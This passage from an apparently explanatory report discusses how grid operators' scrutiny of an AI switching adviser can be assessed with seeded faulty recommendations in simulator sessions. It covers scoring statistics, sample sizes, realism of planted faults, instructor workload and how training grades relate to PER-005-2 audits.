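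Whether B's tendency to refuse is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the adviser makes 200 recommendations a month and two are faulty. On average, A catches 1.6 of the faulty ones and refuses about 20 sound ones, while B catches 1.9 and refuses about 79. B's approach is better only if missing one faulty recommendation does at least as much harm as about 200 needless refusals. That could be true of emergency switching, where a mistake might black out a city, but is unlikely for routine work. The company has to decide how readily operators should refuse before an assessor can grade them on it.

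The signs in these formulas cause confusion because researchers define a hit differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI systems that review recommendations, uses the same convention as the table. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count following correct advice as a hit. Under their convention $d'$ stays the same but $c$ changes sign, so Operator B's lean would be +0.70.

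Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted them, people kept their judgement 80% of the time if it was correct and 66% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a $d'$ of only about 0.43. They cover only cases in which the person already disagreed with the AI, so they aren't directly comparable with A's and B's. Still, they suggest that a company's operators could score well below 2.

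If people are this bad at judging advice, a company might do better to change the procedure than to train them. Berger and colleagues tested one alternative, in which a person and the AI decide independently and a second person breaks any tie. On average, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. This makes it poorly suited to a control room where the main worry is the rare faulty recommendation.

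Airport security researchers have more experience scoring individuals this way. Hofer and Schwaninger found that baggage screeners' results departed systematically from the bell curves that $d'$ assumes. They recommend also calculating A′, which doesn't depend on those curves, and not just the hit rate. A′ is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who is never wrong. Operator A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.87, so their order is the same.

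### How many seeded errors make a fair test

An operator who catches 8 of 10 seeded errors has a hit rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the result is compatible with an operator who misses more than half of such errors or one who misses almost none.

Ten seeded errors are too few for a fair pass mark. If a company requires 8 out of 10, an operator who catches 60% of seeded errors in the long run would still pass about one time in six, while one who catches 80%, exactly the required standard, would fail about one time in three. At one seeded error a session and two sessions a year, collecting ten results would take five years, by which time the company may have replaced the tool.

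Comparing operators by skill is no easier. If A and B had each faced 20 faulty and 20 sound recommendations, the typical chance error in the difference between their $d'$ scores would be about 0.74, more than three times the difference itself. Their leans differ by 0.92, with a typical error of 0.37, so an assessor could be fairly confident that B is quicker to reject. An instructor can therefore give operators useful feedback on their lean well before being able to rank them by skill.

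A company could narrow the interval by pooling its results. If 40 operators each faced ten seeded errors and together caught 320 of the 400, the interval would be about 76% to 84%. That calculation treats the 400 results as independent, but they aren't, because some operators are better than others and some errors are easier to catch. If everyone faced the same ten errors, the company would learn much more about how well its operators catch those ten than about how well they would catch a different one.

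The pooled results are probably most useful for improving the tool. If 36 of 40 operators notice one frozen reading and only 12 notice another, the company should look at how the second one appears on the screen before sending the 28 who missed it for more training.

Pooling results within a crew is more misleading. If two operators each catch 60% of faults independently, together they will catch 84%. In practice they look at the same screens and talk to each other, so the true figure could be lower, or higher if they divide the work well. A crew's score is useful because crews run the grid, but it can't serve as either member's grade.

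A single session is better evidence of how an individual behaves than of their hit rate. The instructor saw that afternoon that Luis didn't check line 2 and that Ruth never opened the panel. Each can practise the missing step the following week.

### Operators who expect a trap

Once operators learn that the sessions include a seeded error, they will look for it. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues soon did so. After they saw their results from the first three tasks, one concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The group fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, though practice and different tasks may explain some of the rise.

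The effect may also wear off quickly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it's weak evidence. Still, it is a reason not to put the seeded error straight after another alarm or failure, because the instructor would learn only that operators are careful when something has just gone wrong.

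Many airports have dealt with the same problem by using threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, so the added images keep security officers in practice and give them feedback. At many airports, under EU rules, officers whose hit rate is too low must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to screening.

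Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray but only 8% for those with a bag. Officers who recognise the artificial images may learn to spot signs that an image is artificial instead of spotting the gun. A seeded grid fault could also look artificial. For example, if the reading on line 2 froze but the voltage from the same equipment kept updating, an experienced operator might realise that the instructor had planted the fault. A company could have a few experienced operators rate its seeded errors for realism before using them.

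A grid company shouldn't seed errors during live work, as airports do, because an operator who follows deliberately wrong advice could overload a real line. A security officer who misses a gun added to an X-ray image has only let an ordinary bag through.

The adviser's error rate also needs to be chosen carefully. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of 35 people who used simulated AI support in medical emergencies, made the AI right 75% of the time so that there would be enough wrong advice to test over-reliance without causing distrust. Participants were told that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. Operators would not tolerate a switching adviser that was wrong one time in four at work, and they might sensibly stop using it halfway through the session. One error in ten is still probably much higher than the real rate, so operators are likely to catch a larger share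 of errors in the simulator than they would at work.

The best protection is probably to vary the sessions, with no seeded error in some and two or three in others, in different tools and at different times. The sessions without a seeded error also show how much sound advice a suspicious operator refuses. A company could also put a seeded error into a storm exercise or a routine emergency drill, so that operators don't associate faulty advice with one kind of session.

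### Simulators, instructors and time

The exercise needs a simulator with a working copy of the company's adviser and a way to freeze one meter while the simulated grid keeps changing. The neighbour's reading has to come from the true state of the grid. A cheaper version could show operators recorded screens and ask what they would do. That would test whether they check the advice, but not whether they compare the result with the prediction, because nothing would happen after their decision.

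Many companies may not have a suitable simulator, because NERC's training standard doesn't require one that runs the company's own tools.

No published figures appear to exist on how many grid simulators can reproduce such tools, or on how many instructors could grade operators who use them. Picault and Goubet remark that experienced operators have little time to mentor newcomers, which suggests that instructors would be scarce, but they give no numbers.

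Suppose a company has 40 operators and runs two sessions a year for each. A session takes the instructor about four hours, with two in the simulator, one for the debriefing and one for preparation and grading. That comes to roughly 320 hours a year, or eight working weeks for one person. Together, the operators also spend 240 hours away from the control room. Large companies could probably manage this, particularly if the sessions replaced some of their existing emergency training. A company with eight operators would need only 64 instructor hours, but it would have to spread the cost of the simulator over far fewer people.

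Nobody has tested how often operators need such sessions. Twice a year matches European pilot training and is a reasonable place to start. Adding a session after a major change to a tool would make sense.

The instructors need training too. Recordings of performances like those of Luis and Ruth would be good for practising grading, because assessors are likely to disagree about both. Ramsdale and colleagues suggest that airlines avoid subcontracted instructors, whose grades may be less consistent if they work for several organisations. Small grid companies might have no other option, and would then need to check those instructors' grades more often.

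Instructors also know where the seeded error is, so an operator who notices a frozen reading at 15:15 can look slow to an instructor who has known about it since 14:20. A second instructor could grade some recordings without knowing which recommendation was faulty. If the second instructor also took until 15:15 to notice, the operator's grade should reflect that.

### Whether a low grade could reach an auditor

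Operators will want to know who sees their grades. British Columbia's edition of PER-005-2 does not protect an operator's training grades. It requires companies to keep evidence of compliance for three years or since the last audit, whichever is longer, and the provincial regulator can order a company to keep specific evidence for longer as part of an investigation.

The risk depends on how the company uses the exercise. If it uses a session to verify that an operator can perform a listed task, the result is part of the evidence for requirement 3. A grade of 1 would then suggest that the company hadn't verified the operator. If the session counts only as emergency training under requirement 4, the company has to show only that the operator completed training with a simulator, not how well the operator performed.

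A company could therefore give auditors the dates and attendance, keep the grades in a separate training file, and use only pooled results without names in its yearly evaluation. That would be legitimate as long as the company verified the listed tasks some other way and didn't hide any finding that an operator can't do a task it has signed off.

However, the company can't promise complete secrecy. After a serious blackout, investigators would probably ask for the training records of everyone on shift, and a company that had promised never to release them would have to break its word. It would do better to tell operators at the start which records it keeps, for how long and who can ask for them.

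An operator who leaves a line dangerously overloaded in the simulator should get more training before working alone, as a pilot graded 1 does. A 2 would normally require only a discussion and another session. Operators should know these rules before their first session.
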